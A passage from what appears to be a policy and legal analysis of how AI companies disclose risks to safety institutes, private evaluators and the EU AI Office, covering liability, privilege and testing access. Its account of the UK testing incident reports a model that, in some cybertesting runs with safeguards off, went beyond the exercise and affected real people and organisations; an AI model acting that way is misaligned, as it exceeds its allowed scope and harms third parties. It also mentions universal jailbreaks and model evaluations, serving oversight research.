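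Only individuals can claim compensation under the Directive, so a hospital could not use it to recover its own losses from an AI-assisted hack. Individuals can claim for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and loss of private data. The Directive exempts free and open-source software only if it is developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so a company that publishes a model's weights as part of its business may still be liable.

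Several articles would affect the memo:

| Article | Rule | Effect on the memo |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | Courts judge safety in light of all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and safety interventions by authorities | The memo can help show that the model was less safe than people were entitled to expect |
| 9 | A defendant must disclose relevant evidence once the claimant has shown that the claim is plausible, within what is necessary and proportionate | The company must probably produce its copy, though the court can protect trade secrets |
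| 10(2) | Courts presume a defect if the defendant withholds that evidence, if the product breaks mandatory rules meant to prevent the harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned | Hiding the memo could lose the company the case |
| 10(4) | Courts presume a defect, a causal link or both if proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that they are likely | The memo could help show that a defect was likely |
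| 11(1)(e) | A manufacturer escapes liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect | The company can hardly argue this after describing the defect itself |

The company can rebut any of the presumptions. It may also argue that a model is not defective merely because a criminal found it useful, and European courts will have to decide when that argument succeeds. If they find a defect, then under Article 13 the attacker's part in the harm will not reduce what the company owes the victims.

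These rules also weaken the incentive to avoid testing, which Pfaff and Sanchirico described. The defence in Article 11(1)(e) depends on whether anyone could have discovered the defect, so a company cannot escape liability just because it never looked. Member states may even remove the defence, either for all products if their law already did so, or for particular kinds of product if they can justify it. A company might still prefer not to create a document that helps claimants prove a defect.

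The Consumer Protection Act 1987, which still applies in Great Britain, covers "goods", but it is unclear whether software supplied on its own is included.

### Documents from the company's lawyers

The memo itself would probably not be privileged, because attorney-client privilege protects confidential exchanges between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice, not technical reports to a government body. But the company might attach something that was privileged, such as its lawyers' view of whether it could safely release the model.

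The leading American case is the Tenth Circuit's *In re Qwest Communications International Inc.* (2006). Qwest, a telecommunications company under investigation, gave the Justice Department and the SEC more than 220,000 pages of protected documents under confidentiality agreements with both agencies. Shareholders suing Qwest then asked for the same pages. Qwest asked the court to accept "selective waiver", which would let a company show privileged documents to the government and still keep them from everyone else. The court refused, as nearly every other federal appeals court to consider the idea had done.

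The Ninth Circuit took the same view in the Superman case. After the theft, Toberoff gave the documents to federal prosecutors, who had promised in writing not to pass them to private parties unless the law or a court required it. He lost the privilege despite that promise and even though he was the victim of the alleged crime. The Eighth Circuit was the only federal appeals court that had accepted selective waiver of this privilege.

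Most of these courts reasoned that the privilege exists to help clients speak frankly to their lawyers, not to encourage companies to confide in the government. In a dissent from a 2002 ruling, Judge Boggs made essentially the candour argument, writing that without selective waiver, companies would usually withhold the documents from the government, so neither officials nor private plaintiffs would see them.

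The Tenth Circuit replied that Qwest had handed over its documents even though almost every court had rejected selective waiver and shareholders were already suing. This is evidence that companies will disclose despite the risk of lawsuits. But Qwest was facing a criminal investigation and had strong reasons to please the agencies, and it still held back another 390,000 privileged pages. An AI company that volunteers a memo to an institute is under much less pressure, so Qwest's behaviour is better evidence of what regulators and prosecutors can obtain than of what an advisory institute can.

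An institute's lack of powers might help a company keep a separate legal protection for "work product", which is material prepared for litigation. A company usually loses this protection only by showing the material to an adversary or to someone likely to pass it to one. In 2010, another appeals court held that Dow had not lost it by showing documents to its auditor, Deloitte, because Deloitte was neither a potential adversary nor a conduit to others (Journal of Accountancy). An institute that cannot punish a company looks more like an auditor than the SEC does. However, an institute that shares findings with regulators might count as a conduit. Companies also run most capability tests to understand their models, not to prepare for a lawsuit, so the results may not qualify as work product.

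Federal courts also normally apply state privilege rules to state-law claims, which include most negligence claims. California's appeals court held in *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004) that a company had waived privilege by sharing documents with federal investigators. In *Regents of the University of California v. Superior Court* (2008), it held that companies had kept their privilege because federal agencies had pressured them into disclosing. A company that volunteers a lawyer's assessment to an institute can therefore have less protection than one that hands it over under pressure from an enforcer. Congress lets banks give privileged documents to their regulators without losing the privilege against anyone else.

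English courts are more generous and generally let a company share a privileged document in confidence for a limited purpose while keeping the privilege against others. In *British Coal Corporation v. Dennis Rye* (1988), they applied this rule to papers that a company had given to the police. In the EU, national law mostly decides the matter in claims for damages.

### When the institute finds the risk first

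The institute can also create evidence by telling a company about a risk it was unaware of. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level* (2026), Oliver Ritchie warns that the British institute "could create legal liability for negligence claims" by telling a company about novel risks. Ritchie wants the UK to have an AI regulator and sees this liability risk as a weakness of relying on voluntary cooperation. He argues that companies currently get a useful free service from the institute, but may become less willing to share their models as the models grow more dangerous.

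The mechanism is plausible. Before the institute tests the model, the company may be able to plead truthfully that it did not know of a danger. After the test, the families could produce a dated warning from government experts, and if the company had released the model unchanged, it would have to explain why it ignored the warning.

The institute's lack of powers might make this worse. Nobody has ordered the company to do anything, so it alone decides how to respond to the warning, and it will have to defend that decision in court. A company that has obeyed a regulator can at least point to its compliance, although most American states treat this as evidence of reasonable care, not as a complete defence.

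Refusing the tests is risky too, because negligence law also covers dangers that a careful company should have discovered. The families' lawyers would ask why the company turned down free testing that its rivals accepted. Ritchie's point is strongest for risks that only the institute could have found, for instance with secret knowledge about weapons. He gives no example of a company that has refused testing for this reason.

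### How much the lack of powers helps

In a private lawsuit, the families can demand the company's own copy of what it disclosed, even if it made the disclosure to a body that is not a regulator. Pistillo and Stix's claim that companies can speak "unfiltered" to such a body is therefore mostly wrong for these lawsuits. A regulator could still help the families' case more than an institute could. It might order a recall, which a European court can consider when deciding whether a product is defective, or find that the company broke a mandatory safety rule, which could help claimants obtain a presumption of defect. An institute can do neither, although its test results might still be useful evidence.

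We can add lawsuits to the earlier decision model as J, the amount by which sending the memo raises the company's expected losses in private suits. J is smaller than the total cost of being sued, because the underlying test results exist whether or not the company sends the memo. In the earlier example, telling an adviser brought a benefit of 2 and cost 1.5 when the chance of the information reaching an enforcer was 0.1, so a J of just over 0.5 would be enough to stop the company from telling the adviser.

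If a regulator detects one concealment in five, a J of 1 would raise the penalty needed to deter concealment from just over 20 to just over 25. The regulator could offset the risk of lawsuits by raising its penalty, but the adviser has no penalty to raise. Private liability may therefore harm a voluntary system more than a compulsory one, even if J is the same in both.

Nobody has measured J, and it could be negative. Jurors may be harsher on a company that hid a danger than on one that reported it, and the memo could be the best evidence that the company took the danger seriously. A developer that told the institute early, followed its advice and delayed the release would probably want the jury to read the whole memo.

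## What have companies shared with institutes that cannot compel them?

Despite the legal risks, several AI companies have let the British and American institutes test their models, though neither institute could have required them to. Most of the public evidence concerns this kind of access. There is much less on whether companies also share their internal risk assessments or early worries, the disclosures for which the candour argument matters most.

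### What the companies promised Britain

In June 2023 Rishi Sunak, then UK prime minister, announced that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give the government "early or priority access" to their models for research and safety. The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) pointed out that nobody had explained what the companies would share.

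A more specific promise supposedly followed at the Bletchley Park summit in November. The UK government told Parliament that it welcomed commitments companies had made there to let the institute test their frontier models before deployment. It also wrote in its summary of the summit that countries and AI companies had "agreed to state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release.

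However, the UK government's statement from the session, *Safety Testing* (2023), contains no explicit promise by any company to hand over an unreleased model. The companies present, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, recognised the importance of working with governments on testing. Nearly all the statement's concrete plans are for governments to carry out, and it ends with a "shared ambition" to work together. The companies may have promised more in private, but without a public text of any such promise, outsiders can't tell whether a company that later withheld a model broke its word.

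Complaints began within six months. According to the AI Safety Newsletter, Politico reported that only Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before release, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available model, without giving the institute time to test it. In May 2024 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that studies data and AI, complained in *Safety first?* that three of the four major developers had failed to provide the access requested. It cited recent press reports, so this is probably not independent confirmation.

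Two executives gave Politico their reasons. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called pre-deployment testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, objected to companies having to go through separate procedures in every jurisdiction and said that Meta's main relationship was with the American institute. Their complaints were about effort and duplication, not liability, but an executive worried about lawsuits would be unlikely to tell a reporter.

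Companies that cooperated gave limited access. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, testers usually had to send prompts through the same kind of interface that software developers use, and they could not examine the training data. A company could also change a model after the test. Small changes can override a model's safety features, so a good result for one version may not hold for the version that customers get.

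### How British access grew

In October 2025 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Parliament in a written answer that the institute had tested more than 30 models from leading companies, which he described as "voluntary collaboration" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). But the total includes models tested after release, some of which the institute could perhaps have tested without the companies' help. Companies may have chosen to share considerably fewer models before release.

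Some of that early access was useful. Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that would have let users develop biological weapons, and OpenAI fixed them all, according to CEPA, a foreign-policy think tank. That December, the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* described how, between generations of models, the time the institute's testers needed rose from minutes to several hours to find a "universal jailbreak", a single technique that defeats all of a model's safeguards. The companies' own work presumably accounts for much of this increase, but the institute had been helping them strengthen their safeguards.

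In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it kept from the public because it feared what the model could do with security flaws. The British institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), and the institute published its findings six days after the announcement. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* says Mythos was the first model to complete the institute's simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. The attack would take a skilled human about 20 hours.

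The institute later tested Mythos 5 without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the testers told the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, but deliberately left internet access on, as they normally did. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

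The institute published a report on this in August, although it reflected badly on the institute's own precautions as well as on Anthropic's model. This is the best public evidence of how far voluntary access can go, because Anthropic let government testers use a powerful model with its safeguards off and the testers published what they found.

By July 2026 the Ada Lovelace Institute credited the British institute with world-class technical capacity, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). It still objected that the British institute relied on companies' cooperation, and now also objected that the British institute's findings were not connected to any regulatory action.

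### What outsiders cannot see

Nobody outside government and the companies knows how often a company has refused. In January 2026 Narayan answered a parliamentary question about whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given the institute their latest models before release, as Google DeepMind had with Gemini 3. He said the government "does not give a running commentary" on such access because of commercial and security sensitivities, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A company can therefore refuse access without the public knowing. Since successful tests tend to produce reports and press releases, the public probably hears about cooperation more often than refusal.

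The depth of access is also unclear. The AI Security Institute claims that its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches" and lets it support their decisions about safety. But The New York Times reported in May 2026 that the institute's researchers do not receive information about how the leading models are trained and created. Both accounts could be accurate if company staff discuss their methods in general terms and withhold the details. There is no public example of a company sending the institute a full internal risk assessment, or telling it about a result the company could not explain. Such exchanges may well happen, but without public evidence of them, it is hard to say that the institute's lack of powers has made companies much more candid.

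It is even harder to learn who controls publication. The institute shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. The August report suggests that Anthropic either could not block an unflattering finding or chose not to. Other companies may have negotiated different terms.

Parliament has had trouble finding out more. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to the institute's director that a request to meet had still not been confirmed after almost two months. The following month MPs questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about how they worked with the institute, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

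### The American agreements and the June order

In August 2024 the American institute signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. NIST announced that these would give the institute access to major new models before and after their release. Later that year the American and British institutes published joint evaluations of an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and of OpenAI's o1, both of which they had tested before release. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed in 2026.

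In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a "voluntary framework" under which companies would show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary by a researcher at a British defence think tank, explains that the government would see these models before any other "trusted partner". A classified threshold determines which models the order covers. The order also states that it does not create a licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

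On 12 June, ten days after the White House published the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used export-control laws to direct Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic had launched Fable 5 three days earlier. RUSI reports that the department cited national security and that the two sides disagreed over a supposed safeguard flaw that adversaries might exploit.

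Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The department lifted the controls on 1 July. According to the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026), legal commentators noted that export controls had never before restricted a live AI service.

OpenAI did not receive such a directive, but it limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the administration's request. By July the administration was deciding which companies could use new frontier models, according to a CNBC report, *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). A White House official told CNBC that the administration did not approve releases, but Lawfare's analysis calls the arrangement a licensing system in practice. That description seems fair, because after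 Anthropic lost two products for 19 days, other companies would be unwise to treat a government request as optional.

### What is a tester's lack of powers worth?

The American testing centre can't switch off a model, but it belongs to the Commerce Department, which can. Nothing public suggests that the centre supplied the evidence for the June directive. Fable 5 was already on sale, so others could have found the flaw. Even so, a company that finds a weakness in its safeguards now has to consider that the commerce secretary, who oversees the centre, has used such a weakness to justify withdrawing a model.

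In the earlier decision model, the adviser has an advantage because q, the chance that information reaches an enforcer, is low. If the adviser's own department is the enforcer, q could be close to 1. With the original numbers, the company would then lose 6 and gain 2 by sharing, so it should refuse.

But companies have kept sharing models with American testers, probably because they now stand to lose from refusing too. As RUSI puts it, "what is offered voluntarily can also be commanded". Officials notice at once if a company withholds a model, so d, the chance of detection, is 1. The company will therefore share if it expects to lose more than 4 by refusing, which is less than a tenth of the 50 it would lose from a sanction.

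The same threat does not encourage companies to share early worries, because officials cannot tell when a company withholds one, and it makes such worries riskier to mention. The American system may therefore get good access to AI systems but little candour, as the model predicts for a regulator. But a regulator would normally have published rules, known penalties and a way to appeal. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported that criticism of the framework's secrecy was already growing in September. On 9 October, Trump's AI task force announced that developers must report security incidents involving their models, which sounds more like compelled disclosure than a voluntary framework.

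American power has also affected what the British institute receives. On 1 September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute, although comparable American organisations had received it. According to The Next Web, the Financial Times reported that no company had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. That claim is hard to reconcile with the earlier reports about Claude 3, unless it refers only to the period since early testing became routine.

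Anthropic gave no reason, and British officials suspected that it was falling into line with the Trump administration. There is no evidence that it was retaliating for the institute's unflattering report on Mythos 5, published four weeks earlier. In October Anthropic published its own investigation of the incident to coincide with an independent report on the institute's website, which suggests that the two were still on working terms.

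The White House's involvement became explicit later that month. It had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to hold new models back from Britain. The request covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all launched on 22 September. It came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to a Politico report relayed by Kelly (2026) in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A senior official justified it by saying "they're American companies". The administration also wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026).

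The administration had reversed its request by 11 October, The Straits Times reported in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The institute has since tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 and published results in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). The institute's lack of enforcement powers hadn't protected its access in September, because a different government was pressuring the companies. A British power to demand models might have given the companies a legal reason to resist, or left them with conflicting instructions from two governments.

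### Evaluators with no state behind them

If companies are more open with bodies that cannot punish them, they should be especially open with private evaluators, which have no enforcement powers and, unlike the institutes, are not part of a government that has them.

In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Both companies set out who controls publication. The detailed terms on which the government institutes test models do not appear to be public.

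| Tester | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six staff with employee-like access | Anthropic cannot veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Anthropic's other evaluators | Less than METR | More limited rights to publish |
| OpenAI's four assessors | Within a scope agreed with each | Assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
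| UK AI Security Institute | Models, sometimes before release and with safeguards off | Terms unknown; the institute publishes some findings and keeps others private |
| American institute | Models before and after release | Terms unknown |

METR used its access to examine how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (November 2026), it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate relied on internal data that nobody could get by testing a finished model. Although METR depended on Anthropic for access, it publicly concluded that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration.

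Before the assessment was published, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, arguing that it could help other developers move faster. Companies rarely give their reasons for withholding information. METR had still seen the evidence. In the decision model, C, the expected cost of leaks, can therefore be low when a company shares evidence with a trusted evaluator and much higher when it releases the evidence to the public. An institute that wants the same evidence may have to persuade companies that it can keep secrets, whether or not it can fine them.

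METR's access is the best support for the candour argument so far. METR can't impose a penalty, and it seems to have seen more of how Anthropic works than the British institute usually sees of any company. But METR differs from an institute in other ways, any of which could have made Anthropic more willing to give it access. Anthropic chose METR and can presumably end the arrangement if the relationship goes badly, and METR has no obvious duty to pass its findings to ministers.

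Anthropic compared the METR staff to resident bank examiners, who work inside large banks for regulators with considerable enforcement powers. If the comparison is apt, an outside body can have such powers and still get deep access.

Private evaluators also offer little protection against lawsuits. A plaintiff could subpoena METR's notes, just as the families in the earlier example could subpoena the institute's, and METR could not refuse on grounds of national security as a government might. If fear of discovery kept companies from sharing information, they should be wary of giving outsiders like METR broad access to their internal data, but Anthropic evidently thought the risk worth taking.

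### Studies of voluntary promises

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied the 16 companies that had signed a set of eight commitments in 2023 and 2024. They broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had outsiders attack its models to find weaknesses. Two researchers, working separately, scored each company on every indicator and agreed on 75.6% of the 480 scores. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

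The average company met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI did best, with 83%, and Apple worst, with 13%. Scores for sharing information varied widely:

| Indicator | Companies that met it |
|---|---|
| Belongs to a forum or mechanism for sharing information | 16 of 16 |
| Shares information with other companies | 9 of 16 |
| Belongs to a forum that shares information on risks | 7 of 16 |
| Shares information with government | 2 of 16 |

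All 16 companies passed the easiest test because they had joined a consortium run by the American institute. Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through the consortium. Only OpenAI and Anthropic passed the last test, because of their 2024 agreements with the institute.

The figure of two in 16 could easily be too low. The researchers counted only what companies had made public by the end of 2024, so a company that scored zero may have shared information without announcing it. Google scored zero, even though Google DeepMind had reportedly given the British institute early access. Several other companies, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also had much less to tell a government about dangerous capabilities. But OpenAI and Anthropic earned their points by letting the institute test their models, which doesn't show that they volunteered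 any bad news.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments, which were vague and included no way to check whether companies kept them. An institute could have the same problem. Unless the institute and a company agree in advance on what the company will share and when, the institute will struggle even to show that the company has fallen short.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed what twelve companies promise in their safety policies. The companies published these policies after signing up to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments or following the Seoul summit where the commitments were made. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, scored each policy against 65 weighted criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

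Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The researchers accept that a young industry will do badly against standards that others developed over decades. But they calculated that a company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would score 54%, three times the median. Companies could therefore promise much more than they do without developing new practices.

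Most companies scored close to zero on promises to look for previously unknown risks. A company that doesn't look for these risks will have few to report, even to an institute it trusts. Many policies also use phrases such as "may consider" for important decisions like pausing development, and some companies weakened their promises in later versions without clearly explaining why.

Stelling and colleagues scored companies' policy documents, not their behaviour, so a company may be more or less careful in practice than its score suggests. California's SB 53 may also lead developers to promise less, because it allows fines of up to $1 million when a developer violates its own published framework. The study does not establish whether this has happened.

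### Why companies cooperate

The candour argument credits the institutes' lack of powers for the access they have obtained, but companies have other reasons to let them in.

One possible reason companies cooperate is that they get free expert help, which fits the British evidence well. An engineer at the institute told The New York Times that companies "actually strengthen their system with us", and the weaknesses found in GPT-5 are a good example. This would also explain why companies share models more readily than training data, since testers can find weaknesses in a model's safeguards without knowing how the company trained it. When the help is not worth the trouble, as Clark's comment in 2024 suggests, a company has less reason to cooperate.

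Classified knowledge probably makes that help more valuable, since the British institute recruits from the intelligence agencies. But this cannot explain why Anthropic shared information with METR, which has no such knowledge to offer. Classified knowledge also matters little for routine attempts to break a chatbot's safeguards, which outside researchers make too.

Companies may also cooperate for the sake of their reputation. Security experts widely cited the institute's findings on Mythos, which supported Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually capable. When Anthropic announced METR's access in October, it was preparing for a public share offering that could value it at $2 trillion, according to *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* (Lloyd, 2026). An independent evaluator might well reassure investors. Reputation gives companies less reason to tell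 an institute about a worry in private, because nobody else will know they did.

Araujo and colleagues suggested that companies cooperate because they want to avoid tougher laws. In Britain the threat of such laws looks fairly weak. As late as October 2026, senior officials admitted to MPs that the government had not decided how or when it would act, yet access had improved a great deal since 2024. In the United States, the events of June made the threat much more credible. RUSI adds that companies also have a positive reason to cooperate, since being on good terms with the American government may win them contracts.

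A regulator could offer most of these benefits too, since it could employ the same experts, hold the same secrets and publish the same flattering results. British experience therefore shows that an institute without powers can get good access to models, but not that its lack of powers is the reason.

Better evidence would be a company giving a model to an institute but withholding it from a regulator. RUSI says AI companies are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access because it is a regulator, but names no company and describes no refusal. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, waited months for Mythos 5, but it cannot fine AI companies either.

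## What can the EU AI Office demand, and what has it obtained?

If enforcement powers make companies more guarded, the effect should show in what they tell the EU AI Office, which can fine them. There is little evidence yet, because the Office's powers over general-purpose models began only on 2 August 2026. By early December it had publicly used just one of them, the power to ask questions.

### What companies must report unasked

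The AI Act places duties on any "provider" that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, usually the company that developed the model. Under Article 53, every provider must keep technical documentation ready for the Office, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

Providers of the most advanced models, those that may pose "systemic risk", have additional duties. The Act originally presumed such a risk if training used more than 10^25 calculations, and a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold. Article 55 also requires providers to test the model (including by attacking it), assess and reduce the risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay".

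The Office should therefore hear about an advanced model while the company is still developing it. But the Act defines a serious incident by the harm it leads to, such as a death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. If an engineer sees a model do something odd in training and no one is harmed, the company does not have to report it.

### From questions to withdrawal

Article 91 lets the Commission demand the documents that the Act requires and any other information it needs to assess whether a provider is complying. Each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and mention the possible fines. A company's lawyers may answer for it, but the company remains responsible if the answer is incomplete or misleading. The Commission could normally demand an internal risk assessment. A general request for any concerns among the company's staff would be harder to justify, because the Office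 has to specify what it wants.

If the answers are not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, Article 92 lets it evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets the rules for these evaluations. The Commission can ask for the model's weights and source code, access to the computers that run it, and the means to inspect and modify the model's state while it is running. It can also ask for every level of access the company's own employees have, and can make the company switch off any logging that would reveal what the testers were doing.

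On paper, this is at least as much as Anthropic chose to give METR. The Commission may also appoint outside experts to do the testing, but it must consider whether they had contracts with any provider in the previous 12 months. That could count against METR and Apollo Research, the evaluators that companies have been most willing to give access to.

Article 93 allows the Commission to tell a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can require risk reduction only after an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern. The Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. The Act calls these measures "requests", but the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one.

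| Article | What the Commission can do | Main condition | Publicly known use by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and answers | It needs them to assess compliance | Requests to more than 30 companies |
| 92 | Demand access and evaluate a model | The answers are insufficient, or it is investigating a systemic risk | None |
| 93 | Require compliance or risk reduction; restrict, withdraw or recall a model | For risk reduction, an evaluation that raised serious concern | None |
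| 101 | Impose fines | An intentional or negligent breach, after a hearing | None |

Article 94 gives providers the procedural rights that EU law already gives to makers of other products. Before they act, the authorities must state their exact grounds, explain how to appeal and normally allow at least ten working days for a reply. Before the Commission imposes a fine, it gives the provider its preliminary findings and at least 21 days to answer in writing. In an emergency, the Commission's regulation lets it keep a model off the market as an interim measure before it opens formal proceedings, if there seems to be a breach and a risk of serious damage.

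These safeguards set the EU apart from the United States, where Anthropic lost two products for 19 days under export-control laws written for other purposes. As Araujo and colleagues argued, institutes without powers don't need this sort of procedure.

### Fines for silence

The official text on the European Commission's *Article 101* page sets the maximum fine at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies whether a provider breaches the Act's main duties, ignores a request for information, supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" or denies access to a model. The Commission therefore doesn't have to prove that a model was dangerous to fine a company for hiding a test result.

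*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calculates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent. It also gives a lower ceiling for refusing information or access, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million, but the official text contains no such lower ceiling.

In the earlier decision model, F was the penalty for hiding a risk and L the loss from a sanction for the risk itself. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for both. Suppose a company expected F and L both to be 50, with a benefit from sharing of 2, an expected cost of leaks of 1 and a one-in-ten chance of a sanction, as before. It would do best to disclose only the risks that the Office had more than an 8% chance of discovering. But L also includes the cost of losing a product. If that raised L to 100, the threshold would rise to 18%.

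Model access and standard test results would probably clear either threshold, but a worry that never reached paper would not.

### Whom the Office can tell

Article 78 requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who applies the Act to protect trade secrets, source code, national security and the integrity of their own investigations. They may ask only for data they strictly need, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it.

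Confidential information can leave the Office. Article 78 leaves the Commission and national authorities free to exchange information and issue warnings, and it does not override duties to give evidence under national criminal law. The Commission may also share confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU if an agreement guarantees adequate confidentiality. Read literally, this would not cover Britain's AI Security Institute, which is not a regulator, so the institute's lack of powers might make it harder for the Office to share confidential information with it.

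Article 78 does not stop the Office from using a company's disclosure against it. The staff who receive a worrying report work for the same institution that decides on fines, and the Act has no firewall of the kind Pistillo and Stix suggested.

When the European Commission accuses a provider of a breach, the provider's outside lawyers and experts can normally read the Commission's whole file without redactions, including documents from other companies, even rivals. They may not show those documents to their client or use them outside the case and related proceedings. Under the Commission's regulation, anyone who volunteered a document is taken to have agreed to this access. The Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases, and a company would presumably ask about that before sharing anything very sensitive.

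### Must a company admit a breach?

EU competition law, from which the AI Act borrows much of its procedure, limits what the Commission can force a company to say. In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Commission had sent compulsory questions to a French chemicals company while investigating a suspected plastics cartel. The Court of Justice held that the company had to answer questions of fact and hand over its documents, even if they helped to prove the case against it. But the Commission could not force it to give answers that amounted to admitting the infringement, because the Commission had to prove that itself. The Court struck out the questions that sought such answers.

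The Court derived the rule from the rights of defence, which are a general principle of EU law, so it probably also applies to the AI Act's fines. No court has ruled on this yet, and the Commission's regulation on AI Act proceedings does not mention self-incrimination.

If *Orkem* applies, the Office could ask an AI company which tests it ran, what they showed, who saw the results and when. It could not demand an answer to "Did you fail to reduce this risk adequately?" It is less clear whether it could demand an answer to "Why did you release the model after seeing this result?" The Court in *Orkem* objected to some questions about the purpose of the company's conduct, but the AI Act requires the most advanced providers to assess their own risks, and that assessment may already contain the answer.

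Under the rule, a company must still hand over a damaging internal memo. The rule also protects only against compulsion, so a company that volunteers an admission in an informal meeting can't later take it back by citing *Orkem*. A careful lawyer might therefore advise the company to save its frankest account for a formal request, and then to answer only the questions it contains. This modestly supports the candour argument, because the lawyer has less reason to worry about what the company tells an institute that never imposes fines.

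### What the Code of Practice adds

The Act states its duties briefly, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, gives more detail. Signing is voluntary. A company that signs the safety and security chapter promises to send the Office its safety framework, which describes how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. It also promises to send a report on each model with systemic risk, normally by the time the model goes on the EU market. In the report, the company explains why it considers the risks acceptable, describes its evaluations and safeguards, and includes any available reports by outside evaluators.

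The Code therefore gives the Office regular written accounts of why companies decided to release their models, which no institute is publicly known to have received. But companies write these accounts for a regulator, so they may leave out earlier arguments among staff.

The Code sets deadlines for what "without undue delay" means in a first report of a serious incident. A company has two days to report after learning that its model may have caused a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The Code also states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. That should help a company that worries about how a report will look, but it does not stop the Office from investigating what the report describes or a claimant from using the same facts in court.

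Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines, companies that signed the Code receive more trust, while those that did not can expect more requests and have to give more detail. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under the Code into account when it sets a fine. This resembles the discount for self-reporting that Kaplow and Shavell analysed, except that signatories earn it by promising to follow a procedure rather than by reporting a violation.

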